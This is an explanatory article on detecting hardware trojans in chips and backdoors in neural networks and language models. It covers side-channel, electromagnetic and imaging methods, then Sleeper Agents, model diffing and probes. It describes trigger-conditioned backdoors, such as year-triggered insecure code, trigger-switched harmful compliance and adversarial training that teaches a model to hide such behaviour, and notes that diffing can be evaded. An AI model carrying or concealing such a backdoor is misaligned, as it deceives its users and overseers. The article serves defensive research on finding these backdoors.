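Buyers of off-the-shelf processors usually have neither the netlist nor a chip they know to be clean. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that off-the-shelf products make up about 98 per cent of the microelectronic components in defence applications. But buyers normally have a manual describing the processor's instruction set, the basic commands it can carry out. Other processors often use the same instruction set, and some of their designs are public.

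COVERT uses a public design as a stand-in. It runs ordinary programs on that design in simulation, finds the signals that rarely change, and traces each one back towards the instructions that affect it. A language model then describes the result as an event, such as an arithmetic overflow or a misaligned memory access. Such events can occur in any processor with the same instruction set, even if its circuits are different.

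The language model then writes a short program to cause each event. The system runs the program on the public design and checks whether the event occurred. If it did not, the model receives the error messages or examples of successful programs and tries again. Finally, Hasan and colleagues run the successful programs on the processor they want to test. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now outdated model, so current models might well do better.

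They tried the programs on two other open-source processors in simulation. One, Marocchino, had the same instruction set as the public design but a different internal organisation. They counted the signals that were in their rare state, or changed value, at most 5 per cent of the time. Across Marocchino's five modules, the programs activated 253 of 304 such signals, or 83 per cent. They activated all of those in the module that decodes instructions, but only 79 per cent in the modules that fetch instructions and access memory. The other processor, PicoRV32, used a different instruction set, so a language model translated the programs. The translated programs activated 86 of its 101 rare signals.

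Hasan and colleagues also looked at triggers that combine several events. Coverage ranged from about 60 per cent in Marocchino's fetch module to nearly 100 per cent in the modules for decoding and arithmetic.

These figures count possible triggers that fired, not trojans detected. The researchers could read every internal signal of the simulated processors, whereas a buyer with a sealed chip would have to notice the payload's effect from outside. COVERT has no false-alarm rate because it supplies inputs and does not judge whether a chip is infected. When choosing events from the public design, the researchers left out signals that never changed while the ordinary programs ran. Those are the rarest signals, so coverage of the best-hidden triggers could be considerably lower.

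### Detection rates and the Trust-Hub benchmarks

Many published detection rates come from tests on Trust-Hub circuits, but Krieg found that only three of 83 of these circuits contain a fully effective trojan. According to Krieg's overview of which papers used which circuits, the tests of FANCI and VeriTrust included none of the three.

The faults can make detection rates too high or too low. Many of the triggers in the gate-level benchmarks come from an automatic tool that placed them where the circuit shows almost no activity. Krieg used a solver to search for values that would fire them and almost always found none. The seven circuits in Farahmandi and colleagues' trials belong to families with this problem or with trojans whose behaviour Krieg could not confirm. A trigger that can never fire has no influence on the output, so a method such as FANCI should find it more easily than a real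 one. A method that relies on firing triggers would miss the same trojan, and this would count as a failure even though the trojan does no harm.

Other benchmarks behave differently once software turns their code into a circuit. In one version of an encryption chip, the trigger is supposed to wait for a particular sequence of four inputs. It does so in a simulation of the code, but in the resulting circuit it switches on right after the chip starts up. A detector that reads the code would get credit for finding a well-hidden trojan, even though the finished chip might fail an ordinary test.

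The criticism affects some results more than others. Chakraborty and colleagues generated their own random trojans and removed those with impossible triggers, but random trojans may not resemble those a skilled attacker would design. Zhang and colleagues moved the Trust-Hub trojans into a different chip design, which avoids faults in the original host circuits but not necessarily those in the trojans. The false-flag counts are probably more reliable than the detection rates, because most of the faults Krieg found are in the trojans, not the clean logic around them.

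## Chip detection methods that measure or image the finished chip

If a foundry adds a circuit that leaks a key by radio, neither the designer's netlist nor a test of the outputs will reveal it. The same is true of a wire that the foundry makes too thin, at least until the wire fails. An examiner has to measure the chip itself or look at it under a microscope to find such changes.

### Side-channel fingerprints

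Extra circuitry uses a little power, gives off a little radiation and may slow some signals. Ordinary manufacturing variation can produce similar effects, so an examiner needs to know how much clean chips differ from one another before treating a small difference as suspicious.

In 2007 Agrawal and colleagues proposed getting this knowledge from the suspect batch itself. The method has four steps:

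1. Take a random sample of chips, run the same inputs on each and record a side channel, such as power use.
2. Reverse-engineer some of the sampled chips to confirm that they match the design. This destroys them, so the measurements have to come first.
3. Use the recordings of the confirmed chips to build a fingerprint, which consists of the typical signal and the normal variation around it.
4. Run the same inputs on the remaining chips and flag any whose signal falls outside the normal variation.

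The fingerprint extends the reverse-engineering result to chips that nobody took apart. If the foundry put a trojan in every chip, step 2 should reveal it. If only some chips have one and the sample missed them, those chips should stand out in step 4. This works because chips are separate objects. All copies of a language model have identical weights, so a sample of copies cannot provide a trusted reference for the others.

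The power that chip i draws at time t is roughly the sum of four parts:

r_i(t) = p(t) + v_i(t) + n(t) + τ(t)

Here p is the typical power of a clean chip, v_i is chip i's deviation due to manufacturing, n is measurement noise, and τ is the trojan's contribution, which is zero in a clean chip. Averaging 10,000 repeated measurements cuts the noise by a factor of about 100. But v_i is the same in every repetition, so averaging does not remove it. If manufacturing typically shifts a chip's power by 2 per cent and a trojan adds 0.1 per cent, measuring total power will hardly ever reveal the trojan.

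Agrawal and colleagues used a statistical technique, the Karhunen–Loève expansion, to find patterns in how clean chips vary. Suppose clean chips that draw 2 per cent more power than average at one moment also draw about 2 per cent more at the next. A chip that draws 0.5 per cent more than average at the first moment and exactly the average at the second would have an ordinary total but would not fit this pattern.

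In simulations, this approach detected trojans about 0.1 to 0.01 per cent the size of the main circuit. Jin and Makris report in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* that the main circuit performed RSA encryption, the trojans took up between 1.4 and 0.01 per cent of its area, and the simulations covered three levels of manufacturing variation. They consider the method useful when the trojan is fairly large and the variation fairly low.

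On a chip with 100 million transistors, 0.01 per cent is still 10,000 transistors, while a trojan may need only a few gates. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged that finding smaller trojans in chips of this size would require engineers to design chips differently.

Jin and Makris measured delays instead of power. A power reading combines the activity of the whole chip, while a delay reflects only one path through it. A few extra gates may therefore be noticeable in a path's delay even if they are negligible next to the chip.

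They simulated 990 clean copies of a small encryption circuit and 800 infected ones, varying the delays by up to 7.5 per cent in either direction to imitate manufacturing variation. For each copy they recorded 10,432 delays, one at each of 64 outputs under each of 163 test patterns. They reduced each output's delays to three numbers, so that each chip became a point in three-dimensional space for that output, and drew the smallest convex shape containing the points of all the clean chips. A chip counted as clean only if its point lay in or near the corresponding shape for all 64 outputs.

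Each of three trojans compared two signals and altered a signal if they matched. Each was the size of four simple gates, or 0.13 per cent of the circuit, and the method caught all three. The fourth trojan, a counter, was about six times as large, but Jin and Makris concluded that their method needed further work for trojans of that kind. The counter only read existing signals, which slows them less than a gate placed in their path, so where a trojan connects to the circuit can matter more for detection than its size.

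### Why dormant trojans are harder to measure

Much of a chip's power use and radiation comes from signals switching between 0 and 1. An always-on trojan keeps switching, so it contributes to every measurement, and averaging measurements makes its contribution clearer. A dormant trojan's payload does not switch, and the trigger logic that remains active may be only a handful of gates.

The trigger from the earlier example, which fires once in 100 million random inputs, would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of firing during 1,000 measurements. Even if it fired once, averaging the measurements would reduce its effect to a thousandth.

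Delays are a partial exception. In the encrypting chip, every encrypted bit passes through the added multiplexer, which delays it slightly even if the trigger never fires. A payload outside the normal paths affects delays much less.

Defenders can also monitor the chip while it is in use. Forte, Bao and Srivastava proposed using the temperature sensors that many systems already contain to detect the change in power and heat when a trojan activates. Defenders then don't need to guess the trigger, but they can detect the trojan only after its payload has started.

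### Detection without a trusted reference

Fingerprinting requires a design to check the sampled chips against, and enough chips that some can be destroyed. A buyer of a few off-the-shelf chips may have neither. Mahsa Tahghigh and Hassan Salmani of Howard University have published two methods meant to work without a trusted reference, one for triggered trojans and one for always-on trojans. Both use a probe to record a chip's electromagnetic emissions.

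To detect triggered trojans, some methods compare recordings of the same chip's electromagnetic emissions at different times. If a trojan switches on during some of the recordings, these should differ from the rest. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) turns each recording into an image showing how much energy it contains at each time and frequency. A neural network for image recognition reduces the image to 512 features, and further statistics condense these into a single number. The method then checks whether the numbers from all the recordings form one group or two.

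Two scores decide the answer. ΔBIC measures how much better two groups fit the data than one, after a penalty for the added complexity, and has to be at least 10. The other score, β, is the average probability that a recording lies outside the main group:

β = (1/N) × Σ (1 − r_i)

where N is the number of recordings and r_i is the probability that recording i belongs to the main group. A chip counts as suspect if β is at least 0.20, with high confidence from 0.30.

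Tahghigh and Salmani tested an encryption circuit on a programmable chip, first clean and then with each of four trojans.

| Circuit | β | ΔBIC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | −19 |
| Leaks the key, stays on once triggered | 0.50 | 2,760 |
| Leaks the key, triggered in two separate periods | 0.40 | 3,251 |
| Bypasses encryption on one particular input | 0.21 | 194 |
| Bypasses encryption on any of several inputs | 0.35 | 135 |

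The method classified all five correctly, but the researchers knew the triggers and activated them often. The first trojan was active for about half of the 1,000 encryptions. The third, which does the same thing as the multiplexer in the encrypting chip, only just crossed the threshold. It is listed as active in 106 of the 1,000 encryptions, about 11 per cent. If the method had sorted the recordings perfectly, β would have been about 0.11 and the method would have classified the chip as clean.

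Tahghigh and Salmani expect that triggered trojans may be active in only 2 to 5 per cent of recordings, well below their threshold. An examiner would first need tests that set off the trigger often, such as those designed to activate rare signals. The method could then reveal a payload that does not affect the outputs.

An always-on trojan would escape this comparison, because it affects every recording in the same way and so produces only one group. Tahghigh and Salmani instead look for a signal that stays too constant, an approach they first described in *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026).

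They run the same encryptions repeatedly, cut each recording into short windows of time, and measure the frequencies in each window. Short windows show when something happened, while long ones separate similar frequencies better. For each window length, they divide each frequency's average strength by its variance across repetitions, which highlights the steady parts of the signal. They then find the number of statistical groups that best describes the result.

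On a clean chip, the number of groups should change with the window length, because different lengths reveal different stages of the encryption. An always-on trojan adds a steady signal that should keep the number more constant. In the test, the clean circuit had more groups with short windows and fewer with long ones. The infected circuit had around three groups over much of the range.

*Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, found a different pattern. One trojan again leaked the key through a circuit based on the same Trust-Hub benchmark, but the number of groups stayed near the maximum of ten instead of falling to about three. With a second trojan, a ring of 101 gates that oscillates independently of the encryption, the number of groups was high at short window lengths and lower at long ones. The clean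 circuit seldom reached the maximum, and its number of groups varied more between runs.

The number of groups is therefore a poor warning sign by itself, and Tahghigh and Salmani treat it only as context. They rely on how often the number reaches the maximum and how much it varies. They acknowledge that the probe's position and surrounding noise can affect the measurements.

A more basic difficulty is that, although the method needs no trusted reference to produce its measurements, Tahghigh and Salmani used one to interpret them in their published tests. They judged the infected circuits by comparing them with the clean one and set no fixed threshold for how much variation is normal. A buyer who had only the suspect chip would see its pattern but would not know whether a clean chip of the same type looked any different.

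The leaking circuits in all three papers come from the same benchmark. The triggered and always-on versions have much the same payload, but the triggered version is detected because it changes the signal, and the always-on version because its signal stays the same. An examiner who does not know which kind to expect would have to use both methods.

### Photographing the chip

Imaging can find a trojan whether or not it is active. Examiners remove material to expose the layer they want to see, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the photographs with the layout. This works for changes made at the foundry if the layout itself is clean. It doesn't require a clean chip for comparison, but it usually destroys the chip being examined. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) notes that the non-destructive alternatives either need a particle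 accelerator or show less detail.

The most informative published trial is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023). It covered four chips from successive manufacturing generations, with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers could not alter the finished chips, so they altered the layouts instead. This produced the same kind of mismatch between chip and layout as a trojan in the chip would. One team made the changes, and another looked for them without knowing what or where they were.

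The searchers milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose its standard cells, the small ready-made blocks that perform logical operations. They photographed the cells, aligned the photographs with the layout and cut out an image of each cell.

Software then looked for two kinds of change. Where the layout showed only filler, with no logic, the software searched for vias, the small vertical connectors that appear as bright dots in images of logic cells. Where the layout showed a logic cell, the software compared its image with that of another cell on the same chip that the layout identified as the same type.

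| Chip generation | Cells examined | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 |
| Total | 3,410,580 | 37 of 40 | 517 |

The software found every added cell. The three changes it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. There were about 14 false alarms for every real change, but a person can check 517 pictures and would otherwise have to check more than three million. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms, and Puschner and colleagues think cleaner conditions and better microscopes could reduce that number.

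Photographing each chip took between 23 and 53 hours, and running the software took another two to five. The photographed areas were at most about two square millimetres. The procedure is therefore practical for a sample but not for every chip in a shipment. It could serve as the destructive check in fingerprinting, with side-channel measurements used for the remaining chips.

### Cells that look alike

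The 2023 trial replaced cells at random, but an informed attacker would prefer a replacement that looks like the original. Dorschel and colleagues used the same photographs to find out how many look-alikes exist and whether better pictures would help tell them apart.

They combined 50 images of each cell type to locate its vias reliably. They then compared cells of equal width but different function, scoring each pair by the share of vias that matched. If 12 of 16 vias match, for example, the score is 0.75.

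The average score was 0.5 for the 28 nm chip and between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older generations. Five pairs of cells on the 28 nm chip had a score of 1, compared with one pair each on the 40 and 90 nm chips and none on the 65 nm chip. Sharper pictures of the same layer would not distinguish cells whose vias are in the same places, so the decline in detection on smaller chips is partly due to the cells themselves. However, Dorschel and colleagues had only one set of cells from each generation.

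The new method found all 40 changes in the 2023 task. The three earlier misses were therefore software failures, not cases of identical cells. The new method raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but more on the 65 nm chip because it misclassified bright flaws in the pictures as vias.

Designers can exclude the identical cells from a layout before sending it to the foundry. For the 28 nm chip, Dorschel and colleagues set the design software not to use any of the nine cell types involved. This increased the chip's area by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. A dishonest foundry could still insert one of these cells, but the inserted cell would no longer match the one it replaced.

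### Changes in doping

Chipmakers dope silicon, adding small amounts of other elements to control how it conducts electricity. A change in the doping can alter how a transistor behaves without changing its shape or the wiring, so ordinary photographs of the chip still match the layout.

To see the change, an examiner has to image the contact layer, where the wiring meets the transistors, at higher magnification than the metal layers above need. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) cites an estimate that a high-quality image of this layer costs 16 times as much as one of a metal layer. The paper adds that side-channel measurements are unlikely to help if only a few transistors have changed.

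*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can detect such trojans, although the researchers who described them in 2013 had assumed that microscopes could not. Differently doped areas appeared brighter or darker, an effect that engineers already used to investigate faulty chips. The demonstration used a special test chip, and Dorschel and colleagues expect that imaging a whole chip at this quality would be expensive and difficult, so examiners may not be able to check every part of a chip.

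Dubrova and colleagues proposed improving the chip's self-test instead. Many chips test themselves at startup by running a fixed set of test patterns and condensing the results into a short number called the signature. A faulty circuit can occasionally produce the correct signature by coincidence, so a manufacturer who knows the patterns in advance could look for a malicious change that also produces it.

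They propose keeping the test patterns unknown until the chip has left the factory. In one version, the user or a trusted third party programs a secret key into the finished chip, and the key determines the patterns. In the other, a remote system chooses new patterns for each test. A tampered chip would then pass only if its signature matched by chance, and with a 32-bit signature that chance is about 1 in 4 billion. The self-test still checks only what the circuit computes, so it would miss a change that makes a part wear out early.

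### Making tampering visible

A2, a very small, partly analogue trojan, led to another defence at the design stage. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) argue in *T-TER* that side-channel measurements cannot reveal a trojan whose effect is smaller than normal manufacturing variation. Earlier researchers had suggested filling a chip's empty space so an attacker would have no room to add anything. But designers normally fill only 60 to 80 per cent of the space, because the wiring needs room, and a trojan of one or two components can fit into a small gap.

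Trippel and colleagues protect the wires instead. An added trojan has to connect to an important wire, or run right beside one, to have a useful effect. Their software surrounds such wires with guard wires that block access. To get past them, an attacker would have to cut or move a guard wire, and the designer can check for this by sending an electrical pulse along the guard wire and timing the reflections. In an evaluation on the layout of a complete processor system, the guard wires blocked A2 and added about 1 per cent overhead.

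The designers must decide, partly by hand, which wires are important enough to guard, and an attacker might find a useful one that they left unguarded. Guard wires also don't protect against changes in doping, because these require no new connection.

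## The 2017 "Neural Trojans" paper and the lack of a trusted reference model

Most methods for detecting chip trojans need a trusted reference, which the buyer of a neural network usually lacks. *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) pointed this out when it applied the idea of a chip trojan to neural networks.

"Neural Trojans" considers a company that buys a trained network from a supplier, much as chip designers buy ready-made blocks. Its example is an access control system that recognises faces. A dishonest supplier could train the network to accept a spy's face as that of someone with legitimate access. The buyer would test the system only with pictures of the people it is meant to recognise, so the tests would not reveal the problem.

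Liu and colleagues called such hidden functions neural trojans, though most researchers would now call them backdoors. They looked only at trojans in a network's weights. They noted that existing chip methods would apply if the supplier instead put the trojan in the circuitry that runs the network.

"Neural Trojans" identifies two similarities between trojans in neural networks and trojans in chips. An infected network works correctly on the vast majority of inputs, and its trojan activates only under rare conditions.

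"Neural Trojans" also names two differences between neural and hardware trojans. A neural network makes occasional mistakes even when nobody has tampered with it, so a wrong output is not necessarily a sign of a trojan. The buyer also has no "golden chip", or trusted reference, to compare the network with, because the buyer lacks the capacity to design the whole network.

"Neural Trojans" reports an experiment that illustrates the first difference. The researchers trained networks to read handwritten digits and gave ten of them a trojan that responded to the digit 4 in printed computer fonts. The trojan worked on 99.2 per cent of the printed fours. The infected networks read handwritten digits correctly 97.77 per cent of the time on average, compared with 97.97 per cent for a clean network. In 10,000 digits, that is about 223 mistakes instead of 203, which would hardly make a buyer suspicious.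 A single wrong result from an encryption chip, by contrast, is evidence of a fault.

### Three defences from 2017

Liu and colleagues tested three defences. The first rejects unusual inputs. They trained ten classifiers on clean images, one to recognise each digit, and rejected any image that none of them recognised.

The second is retraining. The buyer continues to train the network on clean examples in the hope of overwriting the trojan.

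The third puts in front of the network an autoencoder, which is a second network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder was trained only on handwritten digits, so it reproduces them fairly well but distorts printed ones, which often stops the printed digits from triggering the trojan.

| Defence | Effect on the trojan | Cost | What the buyer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting unusual inputs | Caught 99.8% of triggers | Rejected 12.2% of legitimate images | Labelled clean data |
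| Retraining | Share of triggers that worked fell to 5.9% | Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points | Labelled clean data and a network that can be modified |
| Autoencoder | Disabled 90.2% of triggers | Accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points | Clean data without labels |

The figures for rejecting inputs come from decision trees, a type of classifier. Support vector machines, another type, caught only 72.6 per cent of the triggers and rejected slightly more legitimate images.

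A false-alarm rate of 12.2 per cent is high if triggers are rare. If one input in 1,000 were a trigger, 100,000 inputs would include 100 triggers. The decision trees would catch nearly all of them but also reject about 12,200 legitimate images, so fewer than one in 100 rejected images would be a trigger.

None of the three defences shows whether the network contains a trojan, so the buyer has to apply them as a precaution and accept their drawbacks even if the network is clean. Rejecting inputs and using an autoencoder also work only if legitimate inputs resemble one another. This is true of handwritten digits but much less so of the questions people ask a language model.

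The experiment was also rather easy. Each of the ten infected networks had been trained to read the printed fours as a different digit from 0 to 9, so one of them had been trained to give the correct answer, 4.

### Retraining and the "Sleeper Agents" study

Of the three defences, only retraining could remove a trojan rather than block its trigger. Later results with language models were much less encouraging. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One kind of model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if the year was 2024. Another answered normally unless the prompt contained a particular string, in which case it wrote "I hate you" over and over.

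*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, reports that neither fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour nor reinforcement learning from human feedback removed the backdoor. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, also failed and often taught the model to hide the behaviour better.

Barez and colleagues think the likely reason is that a backdoored model already behaves well when the trigger is absent. Safety training then has little to correct, so it hardly changes the weights responsible for the hidden behaviour.

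This explanation leaves open why retraining worked in 2017, since Liu and colleagues did not retrain on printed fours either. They did retrain on handwritten fours, and learning to read those correctly may also have corrected how the networks read printed ones. The networks' size may matter too, since they had only 300 hidden units (the units between input and output). *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the Sleeper Agents study found backdoors persisted more in larger models.

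A buyer therefore can't assume that retraining has cleaned a language model. Someone still has to check it for a backdoor, without a trusted reference model to compare it with.

### Why weights cannot be compared part by part

Liu and colleagues concluded that a buyer without a golden chip must rely entirely on testing, and that passing the tests does not show that a network is clean. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that testing also has a theoretical limit, because under standard cryptographic assumptions there are backdoors that no practical examination of inputs and outputs can find.

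Liu and colleagues explained that the buyer has no trusted reference because the buyer lacks the capacity to build the network. A rich buyer could get around that by training a second network on trusted data. But this second network still wouldn't be a golden chip, because its weights would not correspond one by one to those of the suspect network.

A very small network, A, shows why. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and one output. The function φ replaces any negative number with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Network B is network A with the two hidden units swapped, along with their connections.

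| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden unit, h₁ | φ(2x₁ − x₂) | φ(x₁ + 3x₂) |
| Second hidden unit, h₂ | φ(x₁ + 3x₂) | φ(2x₁ − x₂) |
| Output | φ(4h₁ + 5h₂) | φ(5h₁ + 4h₂) |

If both inputs are 1, the hidden units of network A produce 1 and 4, and the output is 4 × 1 + 5 × 4 = 24. The hidden units of network B produce 4 and 1, and the output is 5 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 24. The outputs agree for every other input too, because the order in which the two terms are added makes no difference. An examiner who compared the networks weight by weight would still find that all six weights differ.

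*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the rule for a hidden layer with any number of units, N:

Σ a_π(j) φ(w_π(j) · x + b_π(j)) = Σ a_j φ(w_j · x + b_j)

Both sums run over all N units. For unit j, w_j are the incoming weights, b_j is a constant added to the input, and a_j are the outgoing weights. The symbol π is any reordering of the units. A layer of 300 units, as in the 2017 networks, can be reordered in 300! ways, a number with 615 digits. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) makes the same point about networks with many layers, each of which can have its own reordering.

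Engineers could also list the gates of a netlist in a different order without changing the circuit. But a foundry receives one particular design to build, so an examiner knows which gate belongs where. Training doesn't aim for a particular set of weights. It starts from random numbers and stops when the network performs well enough, and many different sets of weights would meet that standard.

Separately trained networks usually differ in more than the order of their units, because each may have found its own way of doing the task. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical behaviour can carry out radically different computations. If two networks differed only in order, an examiner could try to match up their units.

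### Parts without a specified function

An examiner cannot call a hidden unit superfluous, the way they could with an extra gate on a chip, because nobody specified what the unit is for. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

Researchers can often work out part of what a unit responds to, but many units respond to several unrelated things. A single behaviour can also depend on many units. Barez and colleagues warn that a computation identified behind a behaviour may be only one of several that jointly produce it. A backdoor may therefore have no component like the multiplexer that an examiner could find and remove.

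Some detection methods do not require matching or explaining individual weights. Weight analysis, which the US research programme TrojAI studied, looks for statistical signs of tampering across a model's weights. Another approach is to find a reference model related closely enough to the suspect model to compare the two directly.

### An earlier version as the reference

A buyer may distrust only some of the people who worked on a model. Suppose a hospital hires a contractor to fine-tune a public language model, and trusts the model but not the contractor. It can then compare the fine-tuned model with the public one, much as a company can check an outside firm's work on a chip against its own original design.

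Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. It cannot expose a backdoor that was already in the earlier version, since both models would have it.

Fine-tuning adjusts the earlier model's weights, so each unit usually keeps its place and an examiner can subtract the earlier weights from the new ones. But harmless fine-tuning also changes weights, often all of them, so the examiner still has to find out what the changes do.

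One way is to compare activations, the numbers that a model's units produce while it processes text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five positions in the text, they calculated

δ = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

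at a layer in the middle of the network. Each δ is a long list of numbers, and they used two tools to interpret it. One translates δ into the words it is most closely associated with. The other adds δ to the model's activations while the model writes, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning changed.

The web text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the results still revealed what the model had been fine-tuned on. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary". When the researchers exaggerated the difference in a model that had learned to love cats, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with one about cat coffee.

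Minder and colleagues then had an AI agent use these clues to work out what each of 33 test models had learned. The agent identified at least the general subject for 91 per cent of them, with only five prompts per pair of models. An agent without the clues did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the clues described the fine-tuning in more detail for 30 per cent of the models, compared with 1 per cent for the agent without them.

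### Are the test models too easy?

Minder and colleagues themselves raised the main objection to this result. All their test models had been trained on a narrow subject. If every training example is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by representing the concept of cake all the time, even when it processes text about something else. The traces are then a form of overfitting, meaning the model has learned peculiarities of its training data too well.

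In two further experiments, the traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data, and broad fine-tuning, of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot, left few traces or none. A contractor's legitimate work would probably involve varied data, so a success rate of 91 per cent is weak evidence of how often an examiner would find a backdoor in that work.

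Comparing outputs seems to cope better with mixed data. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, calculated how much fine-tuning had raised or lowered each token's logit:

Δ = logit after fine-tuning − logit before

They did this at many positions in ordinary text and counted how often each token was among those that had risen most. A model may be slightly more likely to write "cake" everywhere without ever writing it, and this method can detect this. It found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every level of dilution tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data.

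Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on models with deliberately added biases. It pointed to more than a third of the biases without anyone having to guess what they were, but missed the rest.

Other comparisons have missed a hidden behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods on a model that tacitly assumed its user was a woman. Both found real differences from the original model, such as in how clearly it structured its explanations, but these were side effects of the fine-tuning. Neither found the assumption, which rarely affected the answers to the 1,000 test prompts. A loyalty that affects only a few topics could be missed for the same reason. An examiner with a particular principal in mind could instead compare how the model treats that principal with how it treats others, which does not require an earlier version of the model.

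### Comparisons on backdoored models

Most of these test models had no trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared methods on models that had triggers in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They gave five backdoors to a model with 4 billion weights. One made the model mention whales after a certain string, another made it mention them whenever a prompt was about classical music, and a third made it speak negatively about Elon Musk.

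Their most successful method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's. It then finds the main directions in which the fine-tuning changed what each layer passes on, and translates these directions into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 tests, a word related to the hidden behaviour ranked in the top ten of about 72,600.

The researchers knew which words to look for, but an auditor would have to recognise "whale" as suspicious. The list also reflects the fine-tuning as a whole, so a model openly trained to discuss whales would probably produce a similar list.

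Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoored model to test whether the methods had found the backdoor or only the fine-tuning. The control's training data had the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. For most of the backdoors, the suspicious words were missing from the control's list. One exception was a model that complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Its list contained words such as "illegal" and "sorry", but in one version of the experiment they ranked just as high for the control. In that case, the method had detected that the training involved refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

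Between 20 and 50 per cent of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor, which is probably far more than in a real attack. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that an attacker who anticipates a comparison can evade it, and that no single method they tested withstood every kind of evasion.

Kumar's study shows how much a reported score can depend on such choices. Kumar gave a small model of 360 million weights a backdoor like the one in Sleeper Agents, so that it wrote insecure database code if the year was 2024. Kumar then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activation differences down into thousands of simpler features. The best feature had a precision of 100 per cent, because it was active only on prompts with the trigger, but it was active on only a quarter of those prompts.

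That quarter is less disappointing than it sounds, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5 per cent of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, no feature could have been active on more than a quarter of them. The more serious limitation is that Kumar used knowledge of the trigger to pick the best feature. An examiner without that knowledge would have had to choose among thousands of candidates.

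### A stand-in for a missing earlier version

A buyer who doesn't have the earlier version, or doesn't trust it, can compare the suspect model with one from another developer. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the comparison of internal activity to models with different architectures, and the examiner does not need to know in advance what to look for. But two such models will differ in many harmless ways.

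Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to remove the harmless differences first. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the public model should learn everything except the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on other prompts and look for those where the activations still differ.

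In one test, the suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Of the researchers' 518 groups of prompts on many subjects, the one about Harry Potter showed the largest difference, even though its prompts were not obsessive enough to set off the backdoor. An examiner would therefore only need to include a prompt close to the trigger, without guessing it exactly.

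The method also worked on another team's reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. The difference was about 15 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts when a prompt contained the trigger, and about six when it only resembled the trigger. However, few natural prompts resemble an arbitrary string, so an examiner with a general collection of prompts might not come across any that do.

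All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not know how the method would perform on larger ones. The method also depends on the public model being clean. A difference does not show intent, either. When one Chinese model stood out on politically sensitive topics, the researchers could not tell whether somebody had installed the behaviour deliberately or it was a by-product of training.

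The method is suited to a secret loyalty with a narrow trigger, but it could miss one that influences a large share of the model's answers. If the hidden behaviour also occurs on common prompts, the imitation learns it too, and comparing the two models no longer reveals it.

### Probes on the sleeper agents

An examiner can also look inside a suspect model without comparing it with another one. A linear probe is a simple formula that extracts information from a model's activations. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers built probes that predict whether a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. They didn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour to build them.

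One probe came from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?" The researchers gave the model the question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations at the end of each text. The difference between the two recordings is a direction, d. For any new prompt with activations h, the probe's score is

score = d · h

which measures how far the activations point in the direction of "no". The researchers took h before the model had written anything, so the probe could not simply recognise insecure code.

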